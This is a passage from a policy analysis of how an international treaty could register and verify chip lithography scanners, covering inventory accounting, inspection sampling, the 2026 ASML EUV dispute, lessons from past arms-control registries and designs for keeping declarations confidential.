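Plants that handle plutonium as a liquid or powder have to weigh and sample it, and every measurement has some error. If a plant processes 8,000 kg a year and measures it to within 1%, its accounts could be off by 80 kg even if nobody has stolen anything. The IAEA's planning figure for one bomb is 8 kg. The IAEA therefore tests whether the gap between the recorded and measured amounts is larger than measurement error would explain, and generally sets the test to give a false alarm only about 1% of the time.

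When a plant holds countable items, the Department of Energy expects material unaccounted for (MUF) to be zero and treats anything else as a problem to investigate, such as an accounting mistake. The same rule can apply to scanners, which are countable items. If a country starts the year with 343 scanners, receives 12 and exports seven, it should have 348. If inspectors find 347, one scanner is missing, and measurement error can't explain it.

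But a MUF of zero doesn't prove that nothing is wrong, since an unlisted scanner may have taken the place of a listed one.

Some of the supporting evidence, like nuclear material in bulk, can't be accounted for exactly. A fab spills photoresist, throws away old stock and uses different amounts on different layers, so the amount it buys will never exactly match the amount implied by its exposures. The treaty body should expect a difference of a few per cent and investigate only larger ones.

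Clerical mistakes will still cause false alarms. If 1% of the 1,700 notices and list entries estimated earlier contain an error, the treaty body will have 17 to sort out each year.

### How many chips a missing scanner could make

The parties need to know what a missing scanner could produce before they can decide how hard to look for it. The maximum is

AI chips per year = (r × h ÷ k) × d × y ÷ p,

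where *r* is wafers per hour, *h* is running hours per year, *k* is the number of exposures each finished wafer needs on that scanner, *d* is processor dies per wafer, *y* is the share that work, and *p* is the number of dies in each AI chip.

The earlier estimate for an immersion scanner assumed 1.9 million exposures a year, 80% of the 2.4 million that Fedasiuk and Torres call the theoretical ceiling. The table keeps that assumption, along with 60 dies per wafer and a 20% yield, but assumes two dies per AI chip, as in Huawei's Ascend 910C. Its results for critical layers are therefore half the earlier ones.

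| What the scanner prints | Exposures per wafer | Wafers per year | AI chips per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical layers only, two exposures each | 24 | 80,000 | 480,000 |
| Critical layers only, four exposures each | 48 | 40,000 | 240,000 |
| Every layer, two exposures for critical ones | 92 | 21,000 | 125,000 |
| Every layer, four exposures for critical ones | 116 | 17,000 | 100,000 |

In the lower two rows, the hidden scanner works without help from older machines. These rows assume that the 80 lithography steps Fedasiuk and Torres count in a 7 nm chip include each critical layer only once, which leaves 68 ordinary layers.

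The lower rows are close to the Centre for Technology & Statecraft's estimate of more than 100,000 such chips a year from one NXT:1980i, which *Китай накопил 343 установки ASML для выпуска 7-нм чипов* (2026) also reports. The agreement is reassuring but could be a coincidence, because the Centre may have assumed a different yield or number of exposures.

All these figures are upper limits, because the state would also need the other chipmaking tools, memory and packaging. It could most easily approach them by hiding the scanner in a working fab whose other machines have spare capacity.

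Even so, one missing immersion scanner is worth investigating. On these assumptions, it could make at least 100,000 AI chips a year, and five could make at least 500,000. If each chip had only a tenth of an H100's capacity, 100,000 of them would equal 10,000 H100s, more than 600 times the draft treaty's registration threshold of 16.

### How many scanners to check

Inspectors may not have time to check every scanner on a list. If *M* of the *N* listed scanners are missing and inspectors check *n* entries at random, the chance that they pick none of the missing ones is

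P = (N − n)/N × (N − n − 1)/(N − 1) × …, with *M* factors.

Each factor is the chance that one more missing scanner is also among the entries nobody checked. A close approximation for the number of checks is

n ≈ N × (1 − P^(1/M)).

Suppose China declared 343 immersion scanners, the import estimate that Tom's Hardware reports. If five are missing and the inspectors want a 95% chance of detecting at least one absence, P is 0.05 and *n* is 343 × 0.451, or about 155. The exact formula gives 154. The IAEA also uses an approximate formula, and *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* finds that it requires at most three more checks than the exact one.

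| Scanners missing from a list of 343 | Checks needed for 95% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 326 |
| 2 | 266 |
| 5 | 154 |
| 10 | 88 |
| 20 | 47 |

Reaching the IAEA's "high" verification level of 90% would take 126 checks for five missing scanners. Its medium level (50%) would take 45 checks, and its low level (20%) would take 15.

The formula works only if inspectors choose individual scanners at random. It would be more convenient to choose fabs at random and check every scanner in them, but this could make a gap harder to find. Suppose the 343 scanners are spread evenly over 20 fabs and all five missing ones belong to the same fab. Inspectors who visited nine fabs would check about 154 scanners but have only a 45% chance of finding a gap.

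An old machine with a false nameplate could also fool inspectors. The IAEA calculates the chance of selecting a bad item separately from the chance of recognising it. If inspectors recognised a substitute only 80% of the time, they would need about 194 checks instead of 154.

A state might also move one scanner between two fabs so that inspectors count it twice. The IAEA calls this "borrowing" when it happens with nuclear material, and responds by inspecting several sites at once or at short notice. Borrowing a scanner would be difficult unless the inspectors' visits were months apart, because scanners take weeks to move.

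Sampling hardly seems worthwhile for the simplest check, which takes a quarter of an inspector-day per machine. Checking all 343 machines would take 86 inspector-days, compared with 39 for a sample of 154, excluding travel and site access. Sampling is more useful for checks that stop production, such as reading the number on the optics. Once inspectors confirm that a scanner is missing, they should check all the others. The IAEA similarly draws up a follow-up sample when it finds a defect.

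### The 2026 dispute over an EUV machine

In meetings in the first half of 2026, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told ASML's leaders he was concerned that one of its EUV machines had reached China. After a meeting in April, ASML circulated a document in Washington titled "No indication of any ASML EUV System in China", according to *US tells Dutch chipmaker ASML it's concerned*, a Bloomberg report carried by Hindustan Times. That document was the source of the figures above (314 machines in operation, 26 decommissioned and none in China) and of ASML's claims about remote monitoring and transport.

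US officials disclosed much less. Speaking anonymously, they told Bloomberg they had evidence that ASML had shipped China components that could be used in EUV machines and special equipment for transporting the machines. They refused to show the evidence because the information and its sources were sensitive, and wouldn't say whether they had seen evidence of an actual machine. Gore-Langton (2026), in *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*, notes that Washington had aired similar suspicions before without producing evidence.

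According to The Economist's *Has China obtained the world's most important machine?*, ASML told US officials that it knew the exact location of all 340 machines, and by July nobody had shown the company any evidence for the allegation. People briefed on the allegation called it "unverified" yet "not unfounded". The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, said on 2 July that his government was not investigating.

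The dispute combined allegations about a complete machine and about components. The Economist reports that many industry experts thought it highly unlikely that a complete ASML machine had gone to China, but that some believed components could have arrived through ASML's suppliers or other third parties. The officials alleged, among other things, shipments of components that could be used in an EUV machine, while ASML denied shipping any component "specially designed" for one. These statements could both be true if the components also fit DUV scanners.

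Inspectors could have settled the allegation about a whole machine by visiting all 314 operating machines, reading their frame numbers and tracing the 26 decommissioned ones. Based on the earlier estimates, this would have taken about 480 inspector-days, or a year's fieldwork for five people. They would also have needed to compare the number of machines with the number of EUV optics sets Zeiss had delivered, in case ASML's list was incomplete. ASML's remote monitoring is useful evidence, but it comes from the company under suspicion.

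The United States could have greatly shortened the search by naming a building or an approximate shipment date. If inspectors found an EUV machine there, they could tell from its frame and optics whether ASML had built it. If not, it might be the home-built prototype in Shenzhen. Customs papers with an item number, a date and a recipient would have given Dutch investigators details to check about the alleged parts and transport equipment.

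### How earlier inquiries ended

After the 1991 Gulf War, a United Nations commission had to account for the 819 Scud missiles that Iraq had imported from the Soviet Union. Iraq had fired 516 at Iran and 93 in the Gulf War, and used 77 for training and tests. The commission supervised the destruction of 48. Iraq secretly destroyed the other 85, and inspectors later identified engine remains from 83 of them. That left two unaccounted for, although much of the count depended on Iraq's own records of missiles that had already exploded.

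In 2002, a British government dossier still claimed that Iraq had up to 20 long-range missiles, and US intelligence suggested a few dozen. The US-led survey group that searched Iraq after the 2003 invasion found none and judged that Iraq hadn't kept any after 1991. A small number of unaccounted-for missiles had become the basis for much larger claims. So if the treaty body closes an inquiry without accounting for every scanner, it should publish the largest number that could be missing and explain how it reached that figure. The body would have one advantage over the missile inspectors, because use doesn't destroy a scanner as it does a missile.

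The IAEA lost track of machine tools in Iraq after its inspectors left just before the invasion in March 2003. It had been monitoring precision milling machines, electron-beam welders and other equipment that a nuclear weapons programme could use. In October 2004 the agency told the Security Council that satellite images showed widespread and apparently systematic dismantling, including the removal of entire buildings that had held such equipment. Some scrap from the monitored sites had turned up abroad, but none of the high-quality equipment had. No country had sent the required reports of changes since the invasion. The agency had good records of what used to be there, but it couldn't tell from them who took the equipment or where it went.

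In Iran, inspectors lost continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where items have been and in what condition. In February 2021 Iran stopped giving the IAEA access to monitoring data from its centrifuge workshops, and in June 2022 it removed the cameras. Inspectors could still count the centrifuges installed at declared enrichment plants at that time, but not those the workshops had made and sent elsewhere. The IAEA later concluded that it could not restore its knowledge of centrifuge production and stocks.

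Domestically built scanners could also be missing from the registry. If a factory can build 20 a year and inspectors are shut out for 18 months, up to 30 scanners could be unregistered when inspectors return. The treaty body should raise this maximum each month and lower it only when the state produces factory records that match both the optics deliveries and the frames that inspectors can find.

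### Steps, deadlines and burden of proof

No treaty draft sets deadlines for finding a missing scanner. The deadlines below are based on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives a state 10 days to answer another state's request for clarification. For a challenge inspection, it requires at least 12 hours' notice before the inspection team arrives in the country, and access inside the site's perimeter within 108 hours of arrival. Day 0 is the day the treaty body sends its query.

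| Step | Deadline | What happens | Who has to show what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | Day 10 | The state sends shipping papers, work orders and service logs | The treaty body shows the mismatch; the state explains it |
| Interviews | Day 20 | Inspectors question plant staff, carriers and the maker's engineers separately | The state makes its staff available |
| Site visit | Day 30 | Inspectors visit the listed bay and any place named in the explanation | The state produces the scanner or proof of its elimination |
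| Challenge inspection | Day 45, with access within 5 days of a request | Inspectors search a site the state has not named | The accuser gives reasons for choosing the site; the state gives access |
| Finding | Day 60 | The treaty body publishes its conclusion | The treaty body justifies it |

Wafers take roughly three months to pass through an advanced fab, so a scanner that disappeared on day 0 would probably not have contributed to a finished AI chip by day 60. But if it disappeared soon after the last yearly visit, it could already have been printing for months. Inspectors shouldn't wait for each deadline if they have reason to go straight to a site.

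What a state has to prove should depend on the kind of discrepancy. If a listed scanner is missing, the state has to account for it, because it accepted responsibility for the scanner by declaring it. If inspectors find an unlisted scanner, the state must list it at once and show how it got there, and inspectors should look for others from the same source.

When an allegation doesn't include a serial number, the accuser should first have to give the treaty body a class of machine, a place or route, an approximate date and some evidence that inspectors can examine in confidence. If it can't do so within ten days, the body should close the case until new evidence appears. Under this rule, Washington would have had to show its evidence or drop the matter, and ASML would not have had to prove a negative. The rule would sometimes protect a guilty state when an intelligence agency refused to risk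 its source. The agency could still give inspectors an address without saying how it got it, and the inspectors could look for supporting evidence in satellite images or purchasing records.

Once an allegation has met this standard, the accused state only has to let inspectors in. If they find nothing, it doesn't have to prove that no scanner exists anywhere else. If it refuses access, the treaty body should treat the refusal itself as a violation. The IAEA can request a special inspection when a state's explanations are inadequate, but such requests are rare and politically difficult. Baker notes that the IAEA investigates suspect sites far more often under the Additional Protocol, where doing so is politically much easier. No state requested a challenge inspection in the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The scanner treaty could make these visits seem less accusatory by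 having the treaty body choose a few sites each year without any allegation.

States might use false allegations to get inspectors into a competitor's fab. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, three-quarters of the Executive Council can stop an abusive request within 12 hours, and a scanner treaty could include the same rule. If a simple majority were enough, a state's allies could too easily shield it from inspection.

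The finding should be that the discrepancy is explained, that it is unresolved, or that the state has violated the treaty. If a listed scanner remains missing without proof of a violation, it should still count against the state's limit as an operating machine. This would be harsh on a state whose scanner was stolen, but otherwise a state could free up part of its limit by losing one. If a government has lost control of its sites in a war, as happened in Iraq, the treaty body could suspend this penalty but keep the entries open and ask other states to watch for the missing scanners' frame and optics numbers.

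## Who keeps the data and who may see it

Other states need a missing scanner's frame and optics numbers to watch for it, but owners would rather not show them the numbers of scanners that aren't missing. The treaty therefore needs rules on who collects each piece of data, where it is kept and which governments may read it.

Suppose an idle scanner at Port Alder Semiconductor, the invented fab, prints its first production wafer on a Monday. The fab's registry officer finds the restart in the machine's log and reports it to State A's national authority by Wednesday. The authority compares the report with the company's earlier ones and informs the treaty body by Saturday, within the five-day deadline. The treaty body then changes the scanner's status to operating. The treaty body depends on the company and the authority to report truthfully. An investor who saw the notice in transit would learn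 that Port Alder's orders had picked up.

### National authorities

A national authority is the government office that collects data from companies and reports to the treaty body. Nuclear and chemical treaties already use several versions of this office.

Every country with a standard nuclear safeguards agreement must run a system of accounting for its nuclear material. IAEA guidance distinguishes this system, which includes records and reporting software, from the authority that oversees it. The authority needs legal power over anyone who holds nuclear material. It also needs enforceable arrangements with other ministries, such as an education ministry that oversees university research. The IAEA must make full use of the country's own checks, but it also takes independent measurements and draws its own conclusions.

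Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, each state names a National Authority as its contact point and makes violations a crime. Another agency may collect the information for declarations. Tanzman and Kellman's *Collecting Information at the National Level for Declaration* (2000) reported that Canada, South Africa and the United Kingdom gave this job to the National Authority, while Japan, South Korea and New Zealand gave it to other agencies. China coordinates the work through a joint meeting of ministries, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

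Two regional bodies also check their members' records. In the European Union, users of nuclear material declare it to the European Commission under the Euratom safeguards system, according to a Council statement carried by IEU Monitoring (2025). The Commission has its own inspectors. Argentina and Brazil, once nuclear rivals, set up a joint agency called ABACC in 1991, which sends inspectors from each country to plants in the other.

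| Model | Who collects company records | Who checks them | Powers over companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| National nuclear accounting | National authority | National authority and IAEA | License material, demand accounts, require access for inspectors |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | National Authority or another agency | OPCW | Demand reports, prosecute companies that don't file them |
| Euratom | European Commission | Commission and IAEA | Demand declarations, inspect and impose sanctions directly |
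| ABACC | National authorities, which report to ABACC | ABACC and IAEA | Each country's law requires companies to report and admit inspectors |

A regional body would suit the European Union, where ASML, its optics supplier and several large fabs are in different countries. The treaty body could recheck a random sample of the regional inspectors' findings, as the IAEA sometimes does. The United States and China are unlikely to let a shared agency collect data directly from their companies, so each would probably use a national authority.

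That authority would need power over everyone who owns, runs, builds, services, stores or sells a covered tool, and anyone who finds an undeclared one. Otherwise a company that bought an old warehouse and found a crated scanner inside would have no duty to report it.

Fines alone may not be enough to make fabs report. Tanzman and Kellman cite a Swiss law that punished a failure to declare chemicals with prison or a fine of up to a million francs. The maximum fine is little more than 1% of the average price of a new immersion scanner. A permit requirement would be stronger, because a fab that stopped reporting would lose the right to run its machines. Japan made chemical manufacturers keep records as a condition of their permits. British law could also hold a director personally guilty of a company's offence if it resulted from the director's neglect. None of these penalties will have much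 effect if the government owns the chipmaker and wants a scanner hidden.

### The target-list objection

Owners will object that competitors could use the registry to learn when a plant is expanding, work out its capacity, and identify a toolmaker's customers. For example, a competitor that knew a plant had ten standard EUV scanners could work out that they can make at most 1.1 million finished wafers a year.

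Governments also have reason to object because a rival could use the registry against them. A state that wanted to slow a rival's chip industry could use the owner and operator fields to decide which companies to sanction. In a war, it could use the list of sites to choose targets. In *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (2019), Philippe, Glaser and Felten describe the same fear in talks with North Korea. A full declaration would give the United States a map of North Korea's nuclear sites, which would be dangerous if the talks collapsed.

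The objection that a registry would serve as a target list is weaker for fabs than for hidden missiles. Anyone can find the large fabs on a map, and an attacker doesn't need to know which bay holds which scanner. But the registry would identify warehouses with reserve scanners or spare optics, and an attacker who destroyed those along with the fabs would make recovery much slower.

A promise that only inspectors will see the data may not satisfy governments either. In 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026), an article on verifying limits on AI training, adds that states must consider what a rival could infer from stored data with future tools. For example, a few years of idling and restart notices might show which fabs depend on military orders.

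A list that rivals can't check won't reassure them. Suppose China gave its declaration to a treaty body that kept every entry secret and announced only that the list looked complete. The United States couldn't compare the list with its own intelligence. If it then demanded more access, China would have more reason to fear spying and might disclose less. Daley thinks AI agreements could easily fall into this cycle.

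He points to the test-ban talks of 1963, in which the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. They disagreed about other things too, but the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the ones that needed inspections.

### Four ways to hold the records

| Design | Who can read the entries | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full exchange | Every party | One careless or hostile government can leak everything |
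| Central database with graded access | Treaty staff, and other parties up to a set level | States must trust the staff and their computers |
| Records kept at home | The state, and inspectors on request | The state can edit an entry before showing it |
| Cryptographic escrow | The state, until it opens an entry | Nobody can match sealed entries with other records |

Full exchange worked between the United States and Russia, which each sent data to one other government, but it is riskier with many parties. If each of 42 states had an independent 1% chance of leaking the registry in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be 34%.

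The OPCW runs a central database. The OPCW's confidentiality policy (OPCW (2017)) classifies information as restricted, protected or highly protected, depending on whether its release would be prejudicial, substantially damaging or seriously damaging. The state that supplies the information chooses the level. Examples at the highest level include customer lists, site plans and process data. In most inspections, this material can stay at the plant, where inspectors read it.

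The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* limits access to staff who need to know. A state gets at least 30 days' notice before an employee gains access to confidential data about its territory. Staff sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave. But the organisation isn't liable if an employee leaks data, so chipmakers might not trust a scanner treaty without a compensation fund.

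These levels don't keep declarations from rivals. The OPCW routinely gives each state's declarations to the other parties, whatever their classification, because they need the data to judge compliance. A scanner treaty could divide the information more finely:

| Information | Who may see it |
|---|---|
| Each country's total for each class of scanner | The public |
| Fabs, and the number of scanners at each | All parties |
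| Storage sites, frame and optics numbers, bays, owners and status | Registry staff and assigned inspectors |
| Exact overlay and speed, wafer records and customers' orders | Inspectors, at the plant only |

If a scanner went missing, the treaty body would release its frame and optics numbers to all parties. The other parties could compare the fab totals with their own intelligence without learning where the reserves are.

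### Sealing a list with a hash

Some states may refuse to give the treaty body even this much at first. The escrow that Philippe and colleagues propose would let these states commit to the whole list in advance and reveal it gradually. It relies on a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short code. The same text always gives the same code, but nobody can feasibly recover the text from the code or find two texts with the same code.

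For scanners, the procedure would be:

1. The state writes a record for each scanner. It adds a secret random number, and another that the inspectors have just supplied.
2. It computes the hash of each record.
3. It joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this until only one hash is left.
4. It publishes that last hash, called the root, and keeps everything else secret.
5. When inspectors select a scanner, the state shows them its record and the few other hashes they need to recompute the root.
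6. If the result matches the published root, the record is the one the state originally sealed. The inspectors then visit the scanner to see whether the record is true.

The secret number is long and random, so a rival can't work out the record by trying every possibility. Without it, a rival that knew everything about a scanner except its serial number and bay might have 20 million combinations to try, and a laptop could test them all in about a minute. The inspectors' number proves that the state sealed the record after receiving that number.

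The example below leaves out the inspectors' number and uses a toy hash that a reader can check by hand. The hash adds the last three digits of the scanner's treaty number, its bay and its random number, squares the sum, and keeps the last three digits of the result.

| Treaty number | Bay | Random number | Sum | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1004170 | 14 | 389 | 573 | 329 |
| 1004182 | 15 | 652 | 849 | 801 |
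| 1004194 | 16 | 207 | 417 | 889 |
| 1004209 | 17 | 918 | 1,144 | 736 |

Hashing a pair means adding the left hash to twice the right one, squaring the result and again keeping the last three digits. The top two records give 761, the bottom two give 321, and those two hashes give 409, which the state publishes.

Suppose the inspectors choose scanner 1004194. The state shows them its record and random number, plus the hashes 736 and 761. The inspectors compute 889 from the record, then 321, then 409, which matches the published root, and go to bay 16. They learn nothing about the other three scanners. If the state had changed the bay to 18 after publishing the root, they would have got 721 instead of 409.

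With this toy hash, the state could still cheat by lowering the random number by two when it changed the bay. A real hash function such as SHA3-256 prevents this. Finding two texts with the same 256-bit hash by brute force takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts, or some ten trillion years at a billion billion attempts a second. Opening one record on a long list is also easy, since the state would supply only nine extra hashes for a list of 350 EUV scanners.

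Neither side should choose which records to open, because a state might start with its most compliant fabs and a rival might pick the ones it most wanted to see. UNIDIR's *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025) suggests using publicly available random numbers to select missile silos, and the same method would work for scanners.

The lists will also change. Philippe and colleagues suggest that a state publish a new root each period and sign it together with a hash of the previous signed commitment, so that the state can't later rewrite its history. In *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, Perry and Zhukov (2025) go further and keep a chain of sealed records for each warhead. With every change, the state would prove mathematically that the change obeyed the treaty, without revealing what it was. The design combines American and Russian hash functions so that it stays secure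 if either fails. A scanner treaty could pair the American function with SM3, the Chinese standard.

### What an escrow can't prove

A state with five scanners could seal four records and still pass every check above, because the checks prove only that the state hasn't changed its list since it published the root.

Philippe and colleagues partly deal with omissions by building the list from a map. They divide North Korea into 151,200 points, about a mile apart, and give every point a sealed record, even if nothing is there. If the United States suspects a place, it names the point and North Korea opens that record. If the record lists a site, inspectors can wait for the site's normal inspection; otherwise, they need a special one. A similar grid over China would have about eight million points, but China would need only 24 hashes to open a record. The method still works only if somebody suspects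 the right place.

A sealed record can also be false from the start. Perry expects governments to keep their warhead databases accurate because accurate records help them avoid losing weapons, and because a second, fake database would be risky to maintain. Chipmakers need accurate maintenance records for similar reasons. But to hide one scanner, a state only has to leave it out of the records it sends.

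The most practical problem is that the treaty body can't match a sealed arrival notice with the seller's report of a departure, so the registry would lose its nightly comparison of notices, one of its best checks. The secrecy gained is also limited for imported scanners, because the maker already knows the serial number and the first buyer.

An escrow is therefore most useful at the beginning. All states could publish their roots on the same day and open their lists to the treaty body in stages over the next year. After that, a central database would be simpler and catch more errors. States could keep the entries for storage sites sealed for longer.

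### When maker, host and owner disagree

Toolmakers hold data about machines in other countries. ASML, for example, has shipment and service records and says it can monitor its EUV fleet remotely. If ASML reported only through the Dutch authority, the Dutch government could delay or filter the data during a trade dispute. Toolmakers should report directly to the treaty body and send their own government a copy of whatever it is entitled to see.

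Toolmakers' customers may not like having service visits reported to the treaty body. A Chinese fab that thought ASML's engineers were informing on it could hire local ones instead, and the treaty body would no longer get records of its servicing from ASML. ASML's routine reports should therefore give only the frame number, the site and the date of each visit. Host states would also have to release toolmakers from confidentiality clauses in their contracts. Otherwise a company that reported to the treaty body might face penalties under China's 2026 decrees on broken contracts.

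The two sides could also compare their lists without showing them to each other. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) proposes a secure data centre under joint oversight, where agreed code checks private data and releases only the result. The proposal is designed for AI computations, and Harack doubts that today's commercial systems could withstand an attack by a determined great power. Matching two lists of a few thousand serial numbers is much simpler, and a single offline computer that both sides had inspected might be enough.

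Three governments can have an interest in the same machine. For example, a scanner at SK Hynix's plant in Wuxi could be made by a Dutch company, located in China and owned by a South Korean company. China should file the entry, because only the host country can let inspectors in. South Korea should be able to read the entry and object to it, but not change it.

If China declares a scanner idle and ASML's engineers see it running a week later, the registry should show both reports. It should list the scanner as operating until an inspector has read the light source's pulse counter.

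The three governments may also disagree about how secret the data should be. If each could classify the data it supplied, as under the OPCW's rules, they might give the same serial number three different classification levels. The treaty body should apply the strictest level when it shares data with other states, but no classification should keep the data from the treaty body itself. Otherwise China could claim that a Dutch service record is a Chinese secret and block the best evidence against its own declaration.

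## How past registries were kept

Rules about who may read the data matter only if states send it. Nobody has kept a registry of scanners, but governments have for decades declared missiles, tanks, chemical plants, uranium, radioactive sources and satellites. The table compares eight of these records.

| Registry | Binding? | Items or totals | Who checks | Participation | Known false or missing declarations |
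|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New START, 2011–2026 | Yes | Each missile, launcher and bomber | The other side's inspectors and satellites | Both parties until 2023 | No major false entry known |
| Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, from 1992 | Yes | Totals by type, unit and place | Other parties' inspectors | Nearly all 30 parties until Russia stopped in 2007 | Relabelled equipment; more moved away before the count |
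| UN Register of Conventional Arms, data from 1992 | No | Totals by type and country | Nobody | 126 states in 2001; 72 for 2025 | Many missing transfers |
| Arms Trade Treaty, data from 2015 | Yes | Mostly totals | Nobody | 69% of the reports due for 2024 | 23 parties had never reported by October 2025 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, from 1997 | Yes | Plants, and quantities of chemicals | International inspectors | Nearly all 193 parties, many of them late | Albania, Libya, Syria |
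| Nuclear safeguards, from the 1970s | Yes | Items and weighed batches | International inspectors, cameras and seals | More than 180 states | Iraq, North Korea, Libya, Syria, Iran |
| US National Source Tracking System, from 2009 | Yes, for companies | Each source, by serial number | Licensing inspectors | About 1,400 licence holders | Few known losses; weaker sources not covered |
| UN register of space objects, from 1976 | Yes, for about 75 states | Each object | No inspectors, but radar tracks most objects | About 88% of objects | Late entries and vague descriptions |

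### Who reported, and how late

New START has the best record of prompt reporting. The United States and Russia exchanged 1,800 notifications in its first year, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, and 19,852 by early 2020, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working*. That is about 2,200 a year, compared with the 1,700 estimated earlier for scanners. The U.S. State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* reports that each side carried out the maximum of 18 inspections in 2011. They kept up that pace, completing 328 between them by March 2020, when the pandemic stopped the visits just after the treaty's tenth year began. Nine years at the maximum rate would be 324.

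The Arms Trade Treaty (ATT) of 2013 has a much worse record. Its parties must report their exports and imports of conventional weapons every year, but it has no inspectors. *Ten Years of ATT Reporting* (Stohl and Bramlett, 2025) found that 50 of the 113 states due to report on 2024 (44%) had done so by the June 2025 deadline. The number rose to 72 by October and 78 by August 2026, according to the ATT Secretariat, which collects the reports. A report on rifle exports is still useful a year late, but an immersion scanner that went unreported for a year could have printed 100,000 AI chips in that time.

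States volunteer similar information to the UN Register of Conventional Arms. Barely a quarter of UN members reported for 2017, according to *Reporting to the United Nations Register of Conventional Arms for 2017* (2019) by SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that tracks the arms trade. SIPRI had earlier counted 85 to 99 reports a year in the 1990s and a peak of 126, or two-thirds of UN members, in 2001.

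By the end of August 2022, only 40 states had reported to the UN arms register on the previous year, and UNIDIR (2022) warned that participation could be the lowest in the register's history. Late reports raised the total to 65, and 72 states had reported on 2025 by August 2026. Part of the recovery probably comes from a box on the Arms Trade Treaty (ATT) reporting form that lets the UN reuse a state's report for its own register. Of the 50 states that published ATT reports for 2024, 36 had ticked it. A scanner registry could save work in the same way by letting companies send one form to both the export-licensing office and the national authority.

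The Chemical Weapons Convention gave each new party 30 days to make its first declaration, and many missed the deadline. The United States declared its commercial chemical plants in 2000, about three years late. Congress did not pass the necessary law until October 1998, and officials then took more than a year to write the rules for companies. About 90 states now file yearly declarations about their chemical industry, most of them on time.

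The US tracking system for radioactive sources, which are sealed capsules of radioactive material, has the shortest reporting deadline of the eight registries. Hospitals, sterilisation plants and other companies that use them must report each transfer or receipt of a dangerous source by the end of the next working day. Every January they also compare their stock with the government's list.

### False and missing declarations

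A high participation rate can hide large gaps. UNODA, the UN disarmament office, estimates that the UN Register covers around 90% of the volume of the arms trade, because the largest exporters report fairly regularly. But Stohl and Bramlett list 68 states that had reported on 2024 by October 2025, and neither the United States nor Russia is among them. In January 2026 President Trump ordered US agencies to stop taking part in the UN Register (*Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties*, Federal Register, 2026).

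Buyers report less than sellers. SIPRI found that nine of the ten largest arms exporters reported to the UN Register for 2017, but only three of the ten largest importers did. According to SIPRI, some states also leave out transfers they have already published elsewhere. In its ATT reports, the United Kingdom listed no arms imports from 2015 to 2021, although it was among the ten largest importers of small arms in the late 2010s.

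Even when both sides report, the entries may not match. In the public Arms Trade Treaty reports for 2024, four states reported only authorised exports of major weapons, while 12 reported only actual exports. Norway listed the buyers of several exports as "multiple states", so nobody can pair those entries with a buyer's report. The scanner registry would avoid this by matching deliveries of individual machines.

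The largest gap in the UN Register is weapons that a state makes for itself. States may report them, but only four did so in 2022, according to UNIDIR. When a state buys a tank abroad, the seller may report it, but a domestically built tank goes unrecorded unless its owner chooses to report it. A domestically built scanner would raise the same problem.

The Soviet Union reduced its count under the treaty on conventional forces in Europe without declaring anything false. Before signing in November 1990, it moved more than 50,000 tanks, armoured vehicles and guns east of the Ural Mountains, where the treaty did not apply. After protests, it promised to destroy or convert 14,500 of them. A scanner treaty would cover each party's whole territory, but an owner could still ship machines to a country outside the treaty before the baseline date. Drafters could reduce this risk by asking states to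 declare where each scanner was a year before that date. Makers' service records would help to check these declarations.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, 14 states declared 97 former production plants, and inspectors confirmed that the owners had destroyed or converted all of them. In two cases, governments rather than inspectors found undeclared chemical weapons. Albania joined in 1994 but declared its 16 tonnes of chemical agent only in 2003, after finding them in a forgotten bunker. Libya declared its stocks in 2004, but a new government found undeclared munitions after the 2011 revolution.

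Syria declared its chemical weapons in 2013 and has amended the declaration many times since. Inspectors found chemical traces that did not fit its account, and by late 2024 they had raised 26 issues and resolved only seven. After the Assad government fell that December, their organisation estimated that there were more than 100 suspected sites, several times the number Syria had declared.

Nuclear inspectors used chemical analysis to detect one false initial declaration. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation, but the inspectors' samples pointed to several operations. Each year the IAEA can conclude that declared material is still in peaceful use for nearly every state with a safeguards agreement, but it concludes that there is no undeclared material for only a little over 70 states. It is hard for outsiders to judge how reliably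 individual states report on time, because the IAEA keeps its detailed yearly assessment confidential.

A test showed that buyers could evade the US system for tracking radioactive sources by splitting a purchase into sources below its threshold. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, said that it had set up a fake company and obtained a real licence for one source. It then altered a copy of the licence and got a second seller to agree to supply another. Each source was too weak to require tracking, but together they were strong enough. A buyer could similarly acquire several slow electron-beam writers that each fall below the lithography registry's throughput threshold, so the threshold should apply to the combined throughput of a site.

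Space objects are hard to leave out of a registry, because radar and telescopes can track them. But states can disclose very little about them. The convention requires only a satellite's "general function", and governments have registered spy satellites under descriptions that would fit almost any satellite. The scanner registry would have the same weakness in any field that only the owner can fill in, such as the intended product.

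### How long the reporting lasted

Russia suspended New START in February 2023 and had stopped sending notifications by March, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces Under New START*. The United States called the suspension unlawful and found Russia in violation for refusing inspections, meetings and notifications, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New START Treaty*. The United States then withheld its own notifications. The treaty was in force for 15 years, until February 2026, but Russia sent notifications for only 12 of those years and inspections took place for only nine.

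The data exchange on conventional forces ran for about as long. Russia stopped sending data and admitting inspectors in December 2007. NATO members kept sending Russia their figures until 2011, but Russia did not resume its participation, and it formally withdrew in November 2023.

Scanners can stay in use for longer than either of these records was kept, so a machine on the baseline list could still be running long after its government had stopped reporting it. The UN Register and nuclear safeguards have lasted longer, but the Register has survived partly because states can skip a year's report without breaking any rule.

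### Why some records are better than others

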